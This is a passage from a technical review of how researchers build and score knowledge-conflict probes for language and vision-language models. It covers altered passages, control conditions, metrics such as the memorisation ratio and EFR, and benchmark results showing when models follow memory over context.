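All five methods normally replace an answer with another of the same type. In one experiment, Longpre and colleagues instead used answers of a different type, such as replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations as keeper of the gates of heaven. They judged only 16 per cent of these substitutes grammatical. Substitutes of the same type can still be implausible. Their same-type substitute for Saint Peter was the fashion designer Mary Quant. Their "location" type includes both countries and towns, so a question about which country the Eiffel Tower is in could receive the answer "St Ives".

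*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes more realistic substitutes, taken from two datasets that list alternative answers to the same questions. One covers questions with several readings, and the other covers questions whose answer depends on time or place. If the question is which country the Eiffel Tower is in, such a substitute might be the United States, since Las Vegas has a half-size replica. The drawback is that the datasets supplied few usable examples, 448 from the first and only 55 from the second.

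The size of a contradiction, as well as its type, affects whether a model follows the passage. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave text-only models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, with documents whose answers they had altered by varying amounts. The models often adopted the false answer, but did so less often the further it was from the truth. A model's memory rate therefore depends partly on how far from the truth the researcher sets the false answer.

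This complicates comparisons between types of fact. Paraselli and colleagues move a completion year by at most 20 years. If they draw evenly from the 40 other years in that range, one false year in ten will be within two years of the true one. False countries are not limited by distance, so a passage may move a French building to a neighbouring country or to another continent. Models follow passages about years especially often, possibly because the false years are close to the true ones. A researcher could test this by varying the distance for the same building, for example by using 1890, 1909 and 1989 for the Eiffel Tower, and checking whether the memory rate rises with distance.

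### The text around the false answer

NQ-Swap swaps names in the original passage, so the rest of the passage still fits the memory answer, whereas ConflictQA uses passages written from scratch to fit the substitute. Lee and colleagues, who used both datasets, suspect that this contributes to some of the differences between their results on the two.

A passage's length can itself affect whether the model follows it. A templated passage has about 20 words, a REAL-VQA passage about 50, and a ConflictQA passage often more. A longer passage can repeat the false answer and give more reasons to believe it, but it can also contain more mistakes that reveal the falsehood. If one dataset produces a higher passage rate than another, the difference may come from length as easily as from the kind of fact. REAL-VQA reduces this problem by requiring each rewrite to keep the length and tone of the original.

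Tone includes how authoritative a passage sounds. "The city's official tourism website lists it" may persuade a model more than "The Eiffel Tower is located in Japan", even though both support the same answer. Ye and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to imitate Wikipedia and never to mention that it has changed anything. Without the second instruction, a language model might write that the tower is in Tokyo "and not, as many believe, in Paris", which would put the memorised answer in the passage.

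In a study of text-only models and real documents, Kortukov and colleagues found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong memorised answer when that answer also appeared somewhere in the document. A model that gives the memory answer in such a case may not have relied on memory alone, since it could have taken the words from the text. The Statue of Liberty passage above has this fault because it names France as the giver. A search for the memory answer and its other names will find most cases, but not indirect clues such as "French" or "Champ de Mars".

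Generated passages may also share traces that no reader would notice. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to detect whether passages conflict, using a score on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. After ordinary training on REAL-VQA, the model scored 89 on new items from that dataset but 38 on MMKC-Bench, where the untrained model had scored 42 with a few worked examples in the prompt. Some of what it learned therefore did not carry over, perhaps because it was specific to GPT-4o's way of writing conflicts, or because the two datasets contain different kinds of conflict. When the training also made the model identify the pivots, it scored 98 on REAL-VQA and 53 on MMKC-Bench. This version also outperformed the untrained model on two datasets of conflicts that GPT-4o had not written, which suggests that it had learned more than the patterns in GPT-4o's writing.

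### False passages and true passages

A true passage can also contradict a model's false belief, and such beliefs are common enough to study. Xie and colleagues found that, without a passage, GPT-4 answered 49 per cent of PopQA questions wrongly and Llama2-7B 76 per cent. They kept these answers on the grounds that wrong answers are stored in the weights just as right ones are. For example, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the conflicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

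A test needs both directions because a false passage alone cannot separate a preference for memory from an ability to recognise the truth. Consider three imaginary models, each with a simple policy:

| Policy | Believes France, reads Japan | Believes Belgium, reads France |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows memory | France | Belgium |
| Always follows the passage | Japan | France |
| Recognises the true claim | France | France |

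Both columns are needed to tell the three policies apart. The model that recognises the truth gives the same answer as the model that follows memory in the first column, and the same answer as the model that always follows the passage in the second. A model can recognise the truth even though its closed-book answer was wrong, because a passage can remind it of related facts that it did not use at first.

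In one direction, a false passage contradicts a model's true belief, which resembles misinformation. In the other, a true passage contradicts a false belief, which resembles a correction or an update. Paraselli and colleagues test only the first, since they keep only facts that a model recalls correctly. Lee and colleagues allow both when they give a model a single passage, but when they give it two conflicting passages at once, they keep only items where the model's belief is true.

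The two directions are hard to compare because a model's memorised answer to a question cannot be both true and false, so the two columns must use different questions. The false answers are likely to concern less familiar subjects, and the model may be less confident in them. If it abandons them more often, the reason may be the truth of the passage or just this lower confidence. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the two groups on how consistently the model gave each answer beforehand and on how well known the subjects are.

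### Control passages

A supporting passage agrees with the model's memorised answer but matches the conflicting passage in length, style and author. For the Eiffel Tower, ChatGPT would write a second passage describing it as a Paris landmark with its own tourism website. If the model stops answering "France" after reading it, the passage may be confusing or the model may handle any added text badly, since there is no contradiction to cause the change. In the second check by Xie and colleagues, which served this purpose, Vicuna-33B changed 17 per cent of its answers. Without this control, researchers would mistake such changes for effects of the conflict.

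An irrelevant passage is about a different subject but contains an answer of the right type. The researcher might show the photograph of the Eiffel Tower with a paragraph about the Skytree, a broadcasting tower in Tokyo. A model that answers "Japan" has copied a place from the passage without linking it to the building in the picture. This error is more likely when the subject is pictured than when it is named. If 10 per cent of answers are "Japan" with the Skytree passage and 40 per cent with the conflicting one, up to a quarter of the answers that seem to follow the conflicting passage may be the same kind of copying.

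The remaining control is the same text with the original answer in place. Longpre and colleagues used it as a filter, counting only questions that their model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. This rules out passages that were too hard for the model. Even so, after the swap the model often gave neither the original nor the substitute answer. The altered text had disrupted the model's reading as well as setting the passage against its memory.

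Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, used a similar control to study text-only models, some of which had learned to use search results from the beginning of their training. They took 1,000 facts from the training documents and compared three conditions: no evidence, evidence for the true value, and the same evidence edited to support a false one. In one case the edit moved Albert Einstein's birth from 1879 to 1889. For each condition they measured

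$$\log P(\text{original value}) - \log P(\text{false value})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to each value. The figure is positive when the model favours the truth. Evidence for either value moved the search-trained models towards that value, and by more than it moved ordinary models. The effect of the unedited passages is important here. If only the edited ones had moved the models, something odd about the editing might have been responsible.

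For generated passages, putting the original answer back also exposes leftover clues. Suppose that the researcher takes the passage about Tokyo's tourism website and changes only the stated location to France, leaving the Minato district and Tokyo Bay. If the model still answers "Japan", it is relying on the surroundings and not on the stated location. Together with the passages from the other methods, this gives four combinations:

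| Surrounding details | Stated country: France | Stated country: Japan |
|---|---|---|
| French | Original document | Document after a name swap |
| Japanese | Generated passage with France put back | Generated passage |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of the stated country, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the details. If a model answers "France" after the name swap but "Japan" after reading the generated passage, its memory alone was not enough to produce "France", and the French details left in the name-swapped passage contributed to that answer.

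These four passages still do not show whether a model rejected the name swap because the passage contradicted what the model had memorised or because the passage contradicted itself. An invented building can separate these two explanations. The model has no memorised location for a fictitious "Larkin Tower", so a passage that puts it "on the Champ de Mars in Paris, Japan" contradicts nothing memorised about the tower. If the model still answers "France", the cause is the passage's inconsistency, and a similar answer about the Eiffel Tower is weak evidence that the model relied on what it had memorised about that tower.

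## Scoring the answers

After reading that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, a model might answer "France" or "Japan". It might also answer "Tokyo", "I can't tell" or "The passage says Japan, but the tower is in France". The researcher must decide how to classify each reply, then combine thousands of these classifications into a few figures. Different choices at either step can change a probe's result even when the model's replies are the same.

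### Three categories

Papers use different names for memory answers, passage answers and other answers.

| Category | Jia and colleagues | Longpre and colleagues | Paraselli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory answer | Original answer (OAR) | Original | Parametric |
| Passage answer | Counter answer (CAR) | Substitute | Contextual |
| Other answer | Irrelevant answer (IAR) | Other | Neither |

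The abbreviations in the second column stand for ratios. For $N$ items, Jia and colleagues define

$$\text{OAR} = \frac{N_{\text{memory}}}{N}, \qquad \text{CAR} = \frac{N_{\text{passage}}}{N}, \qquad \text{IAR} = \frac{N_{\text{other}}}{N}$$

The researchers score the answers using a memory rate, a passage rate and an "other" rate. They interpret a high other rate as a sign of avoidance or uncertainty, but in their multiple-choice questions it can also result from guessing. Two of the four options match neither the model's memory nor the passage, so a model choosing at random would pick one of them about half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's other rate was 3 per cent, which suggests that it seldom guessed at random.

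### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues combine two of the three counts in a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{N_{\text{memory}}}{N_{\text{memory}} + N_{\text{passage}}}$$

Suppose a probe of 200 items produces 70 memory answers, 90 passage answers and 40 other answers. The memory rate is 35 per cent, the passage rate 45 per cent and the other rate 20 per cent. The memorisation ratio is 70/160, or 43.75 per cent. A model with 7 memory answers, 9 passage answers and 184 other answers would have the same ratio, although 92 per cent of its answers matched neither expected answer.

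Longpre and colleagues tested a model that could answer only by copying words from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero, as expected, because the swap had removed the original answer from the text. But at least 15 per cent of the time it gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute, and this rose to 27 per cent on a set of news questions unlike its training data. No one could have detected these failures from the ratio alone.

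The other answers can also include memory and passage answers that the scoring missed. In the worked example, if all 40 were passage answers, the ratio would be 70/200, or 35 per cent. If all 40 were memory answers, it would be 110/200, or 55 per cent. Longpre and colleagues sorted 40 answers from this category by hand, all from passages with an ordinary same-type swap. Three were forms of the original answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and five were forms of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Another five were different answers that could also count as correct, seven were unrelated words from the passage, 19 were invented, and one fitted none of these groups. If the 40 other answers in the worked example had the same make-up, correcting the eight missed matches would give 73/168, or 43.5 per cent. The ratio would hardly change, because the missed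 matches include both memory and passage answers.

The ratio also depends on which questions the researchers include. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, which it could do without having memorised the answer. For one model, the ratio was 29.5 per cent on questions from its training set and 1.5 per cent on questions whose answers never appeared there. The second figure is weak evidence that the model prefers passages to memory, because it may have had no memorised answer to many of those questions.

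### Matching words and judging meaning

The missed matches above come from exact match, a strict rule that requires a reply to be the same as the expected answer apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation. Lee and colleagues use a looser rule. After similar tidying and a check for alternative names, they accept a reply if it contains the expected answer or if the expected answer contains the reply. This rule accepts "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", but it would also accept "Guinea" for "Equatorial Guinea", which is a different country.

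Paraselli and colleagues instead rely on Llama-3-8B, the same judge that they used for closed-book answers. They give it the memory answer and the passage answer and ask which of the two the reply supports, if either, allowing for synonyms and paraphrases. The three methods would probably treat the following replies differently:

| Reply | Exact match | Containing the passage answer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
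| "Japan" | Passage | Passage | Passage |
| "It is in Japan" | Other | Passage | Passage |
| "Tokyo" | Other | No match | Probably passage |
| "The passage says Japan, but it is in France" | Other | Passage | Probably memory |
| "I can't tell" | Other | No match | Other |

The fourth reply is the most troublesome because each method puts it in a different category. Lee and colleagues make such replies less likely by asking for one to five words and no full sentence, and Paraselli and colleagues ask for one to three words.

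A judge handles varied wording better than a matching rule, but it also makes mistakes. Kim, Min and Jung (2026) checked their judge, GPT-6-Luna, in *Read Before You Use*, a study of how vision-language models use stored screenshots and notes. One researcher assessed 120 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two disagreed on ten replies, and the judge was stricter on seven of them. After weighting to reflect the whole set of replies, they agreed 95 per cent of the time. The choice of judge also affects the scores. On a separate set of 300 replies, GPT-6-Luna and the smaller gpt-oss-20b agreed only 86 per cent of the time.

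Scoring errors in 5 per cent of answers do little harm to a comparison if they are alike in both conditions. If they all occur in one condition and go the same way, they can create a false gap of five points. This could happen if models word their replies differently for pictured and named subjects, for example by adding a description of the picture. A hand check should therefore sample each condition separately.

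### Multiple choice and open answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems because the model replies with a letter. But if the options include the memorised answer, such as "France", the model only has to recognise it, whereas an open question requires the model to produce it.

The answer format made a large difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results in MMKC-Bench. In multiple choice, Jia and colleagues found a memory rate of 0.67 and a passage rate of 0.30, which give a memorisation ratio of about 0.69. With open answers, the rates were 0.44 and 0.40, and the ratio was about 0.52. The multiple-choice result suggests that the model follows its memory more than twice as often as the passage, while the open-answer result is close to an even split.

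The rate of other answers also rose, from 0.03 to 0.15, and some of these may be memory answers that the scoring missed because of unusual wording. Even if all of them were, the open-format ratio would be only about 0.60, so this cannot explain the whole change. The passage rate also rose by ten points, which suggests that listing the memorised answer among the options had made the model more likely to give it.

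Jia and colleagues conclude that the overall trend is the same in both formats, and the average memory rate is higher than the passage rate in each. However, the size of the gap is much less consistent between formats. Open answers are closer to ordinary use, since people who photograph a building rarely supply four possible countries.

If a study uses one question format to establish a belief and another to test it, the two stages differ in format as well as in whether the model has the passage. Lee and colleagues establish beliefs by multiple choice but ask open questions once the model has the passage. A model may pick "France" from a list every time and still struggle to produce it without the list. Paraselli and colleagues avoid this problem by using open questions at both stages, although they also prepared multiple-choice versions.

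### Three answers out of three

A single reply can agree with the passage by chance. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for three replies to each prompt and count the item only if all three match the passage answer. They call the result the external-source following rate, or EFR:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{items on which all three replies give the passage answer}}{\text{all items}}$$

Requiring full agreement makes the measure stricter, as it does with the five closed-book samples. If a single reply gives the passage answer with probability $p$, the item counts with probability $p^3$. That is 73 per cent for $p = 0.9$ and 51 per cent for $p = 0.8$, so a ten-point fall in single replies becomes a 22-point fall in EFR. An EFR of 51 per cent therefore indicates quite different behaviour from a passage rate of 51 per cent. The remaining 49 per cent is not a memory rate, because it also includes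 other answers and items on which the model changed its answer between replies.

Lee and colleagues use EFR to compare a passage supplied as text with the same passage supplied as an image. Since models differ in how often they follow any passage, the researchers divide the difference between the two rates by their sum:

$$G = \frac{\text{EFR}_{\text{image}} - \text{EFR}_{\text{text}}}{\text{EFR}_{\text{image}} + \text{EFR}_{\text{text}}} \times 100$$

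$G$ runs from −100 to 100, and a positive value means that the model follows the image more often. If the rates are 50 per cent for the image and 20 per cent for the text, $G$ is 30/70 × 100, or 42.9. Rates of 5 per cent and 2 per cent give the same $G$, although the form of the passage then affects only 3 per cent of the items instead of 30 per cent.

The lower rates also make $G$ less reliable. With 600 items, rates of 5 and 2 per cent correspond to 30 and 12 items. If the model followed the text on six more items, $G$ would fall from 42.9 to 25. At rates of 50 and 20 per cent, six more items would lower it only from 42.9 to 40.8.

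Absolute rates or differences should therefore accompany $G$, and Lee and colleagues report the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a $G$ of 42.86 on ConflictQA and an absolute difference of 32 points, which together imply rates of about 53 and 21 per cent. Models can rank differently on the two measures. On ConflictQA, GPT-5.4 has a higher $G$ than GPT-4o (15.3 against 9.8) but a slightly smaller absolute difference (10.8 points against 11.6). Lee and colleagues also warn that a $G$ near zero does not by itself show good use of evidence, since a model that almost never followed either form would also score near zero.

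### The log-probability margin

All the measures so far count completed answers. A language model also assigns a probability to every possible answer, and these probabilities can change a good deal before the answer does. Paraselli and colleagues measure this with a margin:

$$M = \log P(\text{memory answer}) - \log P(\text{passage answer})$$

This margin has the same form as the measure Ponkshe and colleagues used. A positive margin means the model favours the memory answer.

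Suppose a model gives "France" a probability of 0.60 and "Japan" 0.30. The margin is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. The researcher then changes something, and the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.42. The margin falls to 0.13, but a model that always gives its most probable answer will still answer "France", so a count of answers would show no effect. The margin's sensitivity is useful when researchers disable small parts of a network to see what each contributes, which is how Paraselli and colleagues use it.

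However, the margin does not reflect the probability of any third answer. Probabilities of 0.002 for "France" and 0.001 for "Japan" also give 0.69, even if the model is about to answer "Brazil". A partly disabled network might well give such answers, so Paraselli and colleagues checked how often this happened. When they blocked the flow of information from the passage to the subject, third answers stayed below 10 per cent for every model. When they disabled parts of the network, Ministral-3-8B gave more third answers, so they removed those cases and found the same trend in the rest.

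The length of the answers also affects the margin. The log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so "Leonardo da Vinci" may score lower than "Monet" just because it is longer. It is therefore safer to compare the same item's margin before and after a change than to compare margins between items.

### Refusals, hedges and answers that report both sources

Paraselli and colleagues instruct their judge to treat a refusal such as "I don't know" as neither answer. The memorisation ratio excludes refusals, while EFR treats them like memory answers, since both prevent three matches. If a new version of a model refuses more often, its EFR may therefore fall even though it uses memory no more than before. The margin does not show refusals, because a model can refuse while still giving "France" a higher probability than "Japan".

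When the passage gives Japan as the answer, a hedged reply such as "probably Japan" still favours the passage, so it makes sense to count it as a passage answer and record the hedge separately. Asking the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that no single reply shows. A model that answers "Japan" twice and "France" once is undecided, unlike one that answers "France" three times, but EFR gives both a zero for that item.

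A reply that gives both the passage's claim and the memorised one may be the most helpful. A museum visitor who asks which country owns a painting might want to know that a recent notice contradicts what the model learned. If the reply endorses one claim ("The passage says Japan, but it is in France"), a researcher can count it under that claim and note that the model mentioned the conflict. A reply that endorses neither needs its own category, because grouping it with invented answers would make careful behaviour look like confusion. The short-answer instructions make scoring easier partly because they prevent such replies, so the resulting rates measure which answer a model gives when it has little room to explain a disagreement.

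### Failing to read and declining to use

A model that answers "France" may have understood the passage and kept to the memorised fact, or it may have missed the claim about Tokyo. A researcher can separate these cases by adding a control question about the passage, such as "According to the passage, which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" If the model answers "Japan" to the control question and "France" to the main question, it can read the claim but did not use it. If it fails the control question, its answer of "France" is poor evidence that it preferred its memory.

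Kim and colleagues built a test of this kind for models that answer questions from an external memory, a store of screenshots and notes from a software agent's earlier work. This store is part of the model's context, not its weights. The researchers replaced one fact that the answer depended on with a plausible alternative and left the question unchanged. In the notes, they changed the words, for example from one application's name to another's. In the screenshots, they erased the original words and drew new ones in the same place, so that the file name "main_yolo.py" became "detect.py".

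They then measured two rates. Probe Follow is how often the model gives the altered fact when asked for it directly, and Use Follow is how often its answer to the original question reflects that fact. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B, before any further training, were:

| Where the altered fact was | Items | Probe Follow | Use Follow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In a screenshot | 115 | 88.7% | 48.7% |
| In the notes | 732 | 88.5% | 40.0% |

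The model could read most of the altered facts but used fewer than half of them. It read the fact but did not use it on at least 40 per cent of screenshot items and 48.5 per cent of note items, figures found by subtracting the rate of use from the rate of reading. How well a model reads the facts is also a poor guide to how often it uses them. Two versions of the model, trained differently, read the altered screenshots about equally well (86 and 88 per cent), but one used the altered facts on 46 per cent of items and the other on 57 per cent.

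These failures do not show that the model preferred memorised knowledge. It is unlikely to have learned in training which file a particular agent had open, so it usually had no memorised answer to prefer. In a related test with unaltered facts, Kim and colleagues retried questions that the model had got wrong despite reading every relevant fact correctly. When they gave it only those facts instead of the full store, it answered about 89 per cent correctly. Much of the difficulty therefore came from using the facts amid everything else in the context. A conflict probe with a short passage should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

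The control question also has a limitation. Because it includes the words "according to the passage", a correct reply shows that the model can find the claim when directed to the text. The model may not have found it when answering the main question.

For passages rendered as images, Lee and colleagues used a simpler control, asking three models to copy out the text. The copies scored between 98 and 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the same order. Illegible text is therefore unlikely to explain those models' answers. But a model can copy a sentence without connecting it to the question, so this is a weaker check than asking for the fact.

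When the subject is pictured, the researcher should ask the control question twice, once with the tower's name and once with its photograph. A model that answers "Japan" only when given the name has read the passage but failed to link the photograph to the building in the text.

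## How the result depends on the fact and the model

Jia and colleagues tested ten vision-language models on MMKC-Bench and concluded that the models rely more on memory than on the evidence they receive. They released the first results in May 2025 and added Gemini 2.5 Pro for the conference paper of 2026. The other nine models, all from 2024 or 2025, were four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, four sizes of InternVL3 (from Shanghai AI Lab) and GPT-4o mini. Before each question, a model received either one false item, consisting of a picture and an altered description, or two items with different false answers. The paper gives full figures for four of the models (in per cent):

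| Model | Question format | One item: memory | One item: passage | Two items: memory | Two items: passage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Multiple choice | 67 | 30 | 70 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 44 | 40 | 38 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | Multiple choice | 49 | 41 | 46 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | Open | 43 | 33 | 30 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | Multiple choice | 66 | 27 | 62 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | Open | 56 | 21 | 58 | 24 |
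| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multiple choice | 65 | 27 | 63 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open | 49 | 35 | 51 | 25 |

With one false item, the memory rate exceeds the passage rate in every row. Gemini's figures are plain means of the benchmark's three question types, while the other models' figures weight each type by its number of items, so the two are not quite comparable. With the same weighting, Gemini's multiple-choice rates would be about 62 per cent memory and 30 per cent passage. The paper's text and table disagree about the number of images (2,701 against 3,381) and the number of items, but the difference of twenty items could change an overall rate by little more than one percentage point.

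### What the average hides

In nearly half the items, the model has to identify what a picture shows after reading a description that gives the subject a false name. It answers from memory far more often than from the description on these items, perhaps because it can also check the name against the picture. On multiple-choice questions of this type, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a memory rate of 81 per cent and a passage rate of 15 per cent. On questions about facts, such as a person's nationality or a brand's founder, the two rates were almost equal, at 50 and 48 per cent.

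With open answers, the models usually followed the passage on questions about facts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the passage answer to 62 per cent of these questions and the memory answer to 26 per cent. The passage answer was also more common for InternVL3-8B (53 to 27) and GPT-4o mini (47 to 36), but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro (35 to 46). The overall result therefore depends on the mix of questions. Facts make up 47 per cent of the items, excluding the small group about gestures and symbols. If facts made up 57 per cent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's open answers would match the passage more often than memory overall.

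The differences between kinds of fact are even larger. The table shows passage rates with one false item. The open-answer figures come from the preprint by Jia and colleagues, which has none for Gemini.

| Fact | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, open | GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, open | Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiple choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person: birth year | 96 | 88 | 73 | 96 | 64 |
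| Person: nationality | 71 | 58 | 70 | 62 | 63 |
| Person: occupation | 5 | 27 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Brand: founding year | 91 | 89 | 77 | 96 | 78 |
| Brand: founder | 20 | 80 | 23 | 20 | 7 |
| Brand: main product | 4 | 30 | 15 | 7 | 7 |

In multiple choice, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the passage on 96 per cent of birth years and 5 per cent of occupations. This gap is too large to be due to chance, since each figure is based on roughly 149 questions, about one for each celebrity in the benchmark. The result for founders depends heavily on the question format. When the models had to produce a name themselves rather than choose from a list, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the passage 80 per cent of the time, up from 20, and InternVL3-8B 85 per cent, up from 28. These models may recognise a founder's name in a list without being able to recall it reliably.

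### Why passages win on birth years

Missing knowledge cannot fully explain why models follow passages, because they also do so on birth years they have recalled correctly. In tests that Paraselli and colleagues published in September 2026, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the memory answer on just 3 of 142 such pairs (2 per cent), whether the question named the person or showed a picture. But it gave the memory answer on 61 per cent of occupation pairs with a picture. None of the seven models they tested gave the memory answer on more than 7 per cent of recalled birth years.

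Another possible reason is that the false years are close to the true ones. Jia and colleagues used a language model to write their false descriptions, and the example they gave it changes Elon Musk's birth year from 1971 to 1975 or 1977, but his occupation from businessman to singer or chef. Text-only experiments by Wu and colleagues in 2024 support this explanation. When asked what year a congressman became a committee chairman, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory, one year too early. It changed its answer to 1965 when a document gave that year, but still answered 1975 when the document gave 1899.

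More recent evidence on distance is mixed. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) studied text-only models that received false answers from a software tool. When the false answers were more distant from the truth, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training kept its correct answer 19 percentage points more often. The four instruction-trained models showed no significant effect of this kind. Closeness also does not explain the nationality results in MMKC-Bench. The worked example makes a large change, turning Musk from American to Chinese or Indian, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the passage on 71 per cent of nationality questions.

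A model may also hold numbers weakly even when it can recall them. Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a document's answer more often when they had assigned a lower probability to their own. Suppose that, without a passage, a model gives the correct birth year a probability of 0.4 and the false year, four years later, 0.1. For the same person's occupation, it gives "businessman" 0.9 and "chef" 0.001. It answers both questions correctly, but the log-probability margins are very different:

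$$\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 1.4, \qquad \log\frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 6.8$$

The passage can change the model's answer much more easily for the birth year. In this example, the model's memory is weak and its uncertainty is spread over neighbouring years, so it already gives some probability to the nearby year in the passage.

Paraselli and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the memory signal is weak for birth years. They disabled parts of the network that normally help to retrieve facts about a subject. This moved the models towards the passage answer for occupations, building locations and artists, especially when the subject was pictured, but not for birth years. That suggests these parts contributed little to the memory answer for birth years. The researchers propose that models may store birth years differently or not at all. Not storing them at all is hard to reconcile with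 the researchers' own recall check, unless some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

However, models follow the passage less often for some kinds of year. Ministral-3-8B kept the memorised completion year of a building on 56 per cent of pairs when the building was named and 69 per cent when it was pictured, even though the false years were within 20 years of the true ones. It kept none of the memorised birth years. These figures come from only 32 building pairs and 34 birth-year pairs, but the difference is large, so a general weakness with numbers cannot be the whole explanation, at least for this model.

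Clues in the picture may explain some, but not all, of why models keep their memorised answer more often for occupations than for birth years. A basketball jersey suggests a profession, while a face gives only a rough idea of a birth year. When the subject was named instead of pictured, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still kept its memorised answer on 26 per cent of occupation pairs and 2 per cent of birth-year pairs. That gap is 24 points, compared with 59 when the subject was pictured.

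The facts also differ in whether they allow more than one answer. A person has one birth year but can have several occupations, and a brand can have several main products. One of the prompts used by Paraselli and colleagues asks what a person is most famous for. A model could accept a passage saying that Taylor Swift is a novelist and still answer "singer" to that question. In some cases, a model that gives a memorised occupation may therefore have accepted the passage. This would fit the low passage rates for occupations and products in MMKC-Bench, but not all the results elsewhere. A building stands in only one country, yet Ministral-3-8B gave the country it had memorised on at least 89 per cent of pairs.

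No published experiment separates these explanations. A researcher could do so by choosing birth years and occupations to which a model assigns equal probability, varying how much the false answer differs from the true one, and asking only questions that allow a single answer.

### The effect of model size

In MMKC-Bench, the memory rate generally rose with size in both the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families. Jia and colleagues suggest that larger models have seen more training data and developed stronger ways of resolving conflicts. The results of Paraselli and colleagues for three of the same Qwen models show no such steady rise. These are the memory rates for pictured subjects, in per cent:

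| Fact | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Celebrity: occupation | 61 | 60 | 22 |
| Celebrity: nationality | 30 | 68 | 5 |
| Building: country | 35 | 83 | 56 |
| Artwork: artist | 52 | 64 | 24 |

The largest model had the lowest memory rate on three of the four facts. In the Gemma-3 family, the memory rate for a pictured building's country fell from 83 per cent in the 12B model to 3 per cent in the 27B model.

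The two studies may disagree because only Paraselli and colleagues excluded facts that the model could not recall. Suppose a small model can recall 40 per cent of the facts in a test and a large one can recall 80 per cent. If each gives its memorised answer for half the facts it can recall and follows the passage for the rest of the test, their memory rates will be 20 and 40 per cent. The larger model's rate is higher only because it can recall more facts. This effect could explain part of the rise in MMKC-Bench, although differences in the passages and question formats may also matter.

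In text-only models, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of knowledge. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 such models with short contradictions such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and memory rate (1 would mean a perfect match in order). They also knew more. In the Pythia family, correct recall without a contradiction rose from 13 per cent in the smallest model to 53 per cent in the largest. Some small models could recall none of the book authors, so their low memory rates on that fact are weak evidence of a preference for the passage.

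Later training can matter as much as size. Developers usually start with a base model that has learned to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions or to reason. The instruction-trained versions of Ministral-3 gave memory answers about capitals 41 percentage points more often than the base versions, while the reasoning versions gave them 14 points less often. Instruction-trained and reasoning models of the same size, built from the same base model, therefore differed by 55 points on average. In the Qwen3 family, further training lowered the rate of memory answers by 13 points across all facts.

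Model rankings also depend on the wording of the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues changed Qwen3-14B's memory rate by 95 points when they replaced a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Varlamov and colleagues found that no ranking of their models held under all three versions of their instructions. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two models on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that they would differ in the same way on other prompts.

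### Adding a second false item

A second false item raised the passage rate in some tests but not in others. The largest increase was for InternVL3-8B with open answers, from 33 to 54 per cent. In multiple choice, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 30 to 28 per cent. Gemini's apparent fall with open answers, from 35 to 25 per cent, is almost entirely due to how the rate was averaged across question types. When each type is weighted by its number of items, the rate stays at about 29 per cent.

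Part of the increase may come from the scoring. The two items give different false answers, such as 1974 and 1979 for Musk's birth year, and an answer that matches either presumably counts as a passage answer. In multiple choice, a model that guesses at random would then match the evidence half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The memory rate doesn't have this problem because it still counts only one answer. It fell from 43 to 30 per cent for InternVL3-8B with open answers and from 44 to 38 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but rose from 56 to 58 for GPT-4o mini.

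Jia and colleagues describe the second item as more external evidence and find that its effect is limited. But when two sources disagree, a model may rely on neither. To test the effect of more evidence, a researcher would need a second passage that supports the same false answer, such as another independent account that puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo.

### Detecting a conflict when asked

Jia and colleagues also asked the models to say, yes or no, whether the evidence contained a conflict. Some of the evidence was accurate and some was false. Average accuracy was 79 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 75 for InternVL3-8B, 76 for GPT-4o mini and 78 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent, because the averages give equal weight to cases with and without a conflict.

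The models did less well at catching false facts about people and brands:

| Model | Accurate evidence: correctly answered "no" | False evidence: correctly answered "yes" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% | 51% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 69% |

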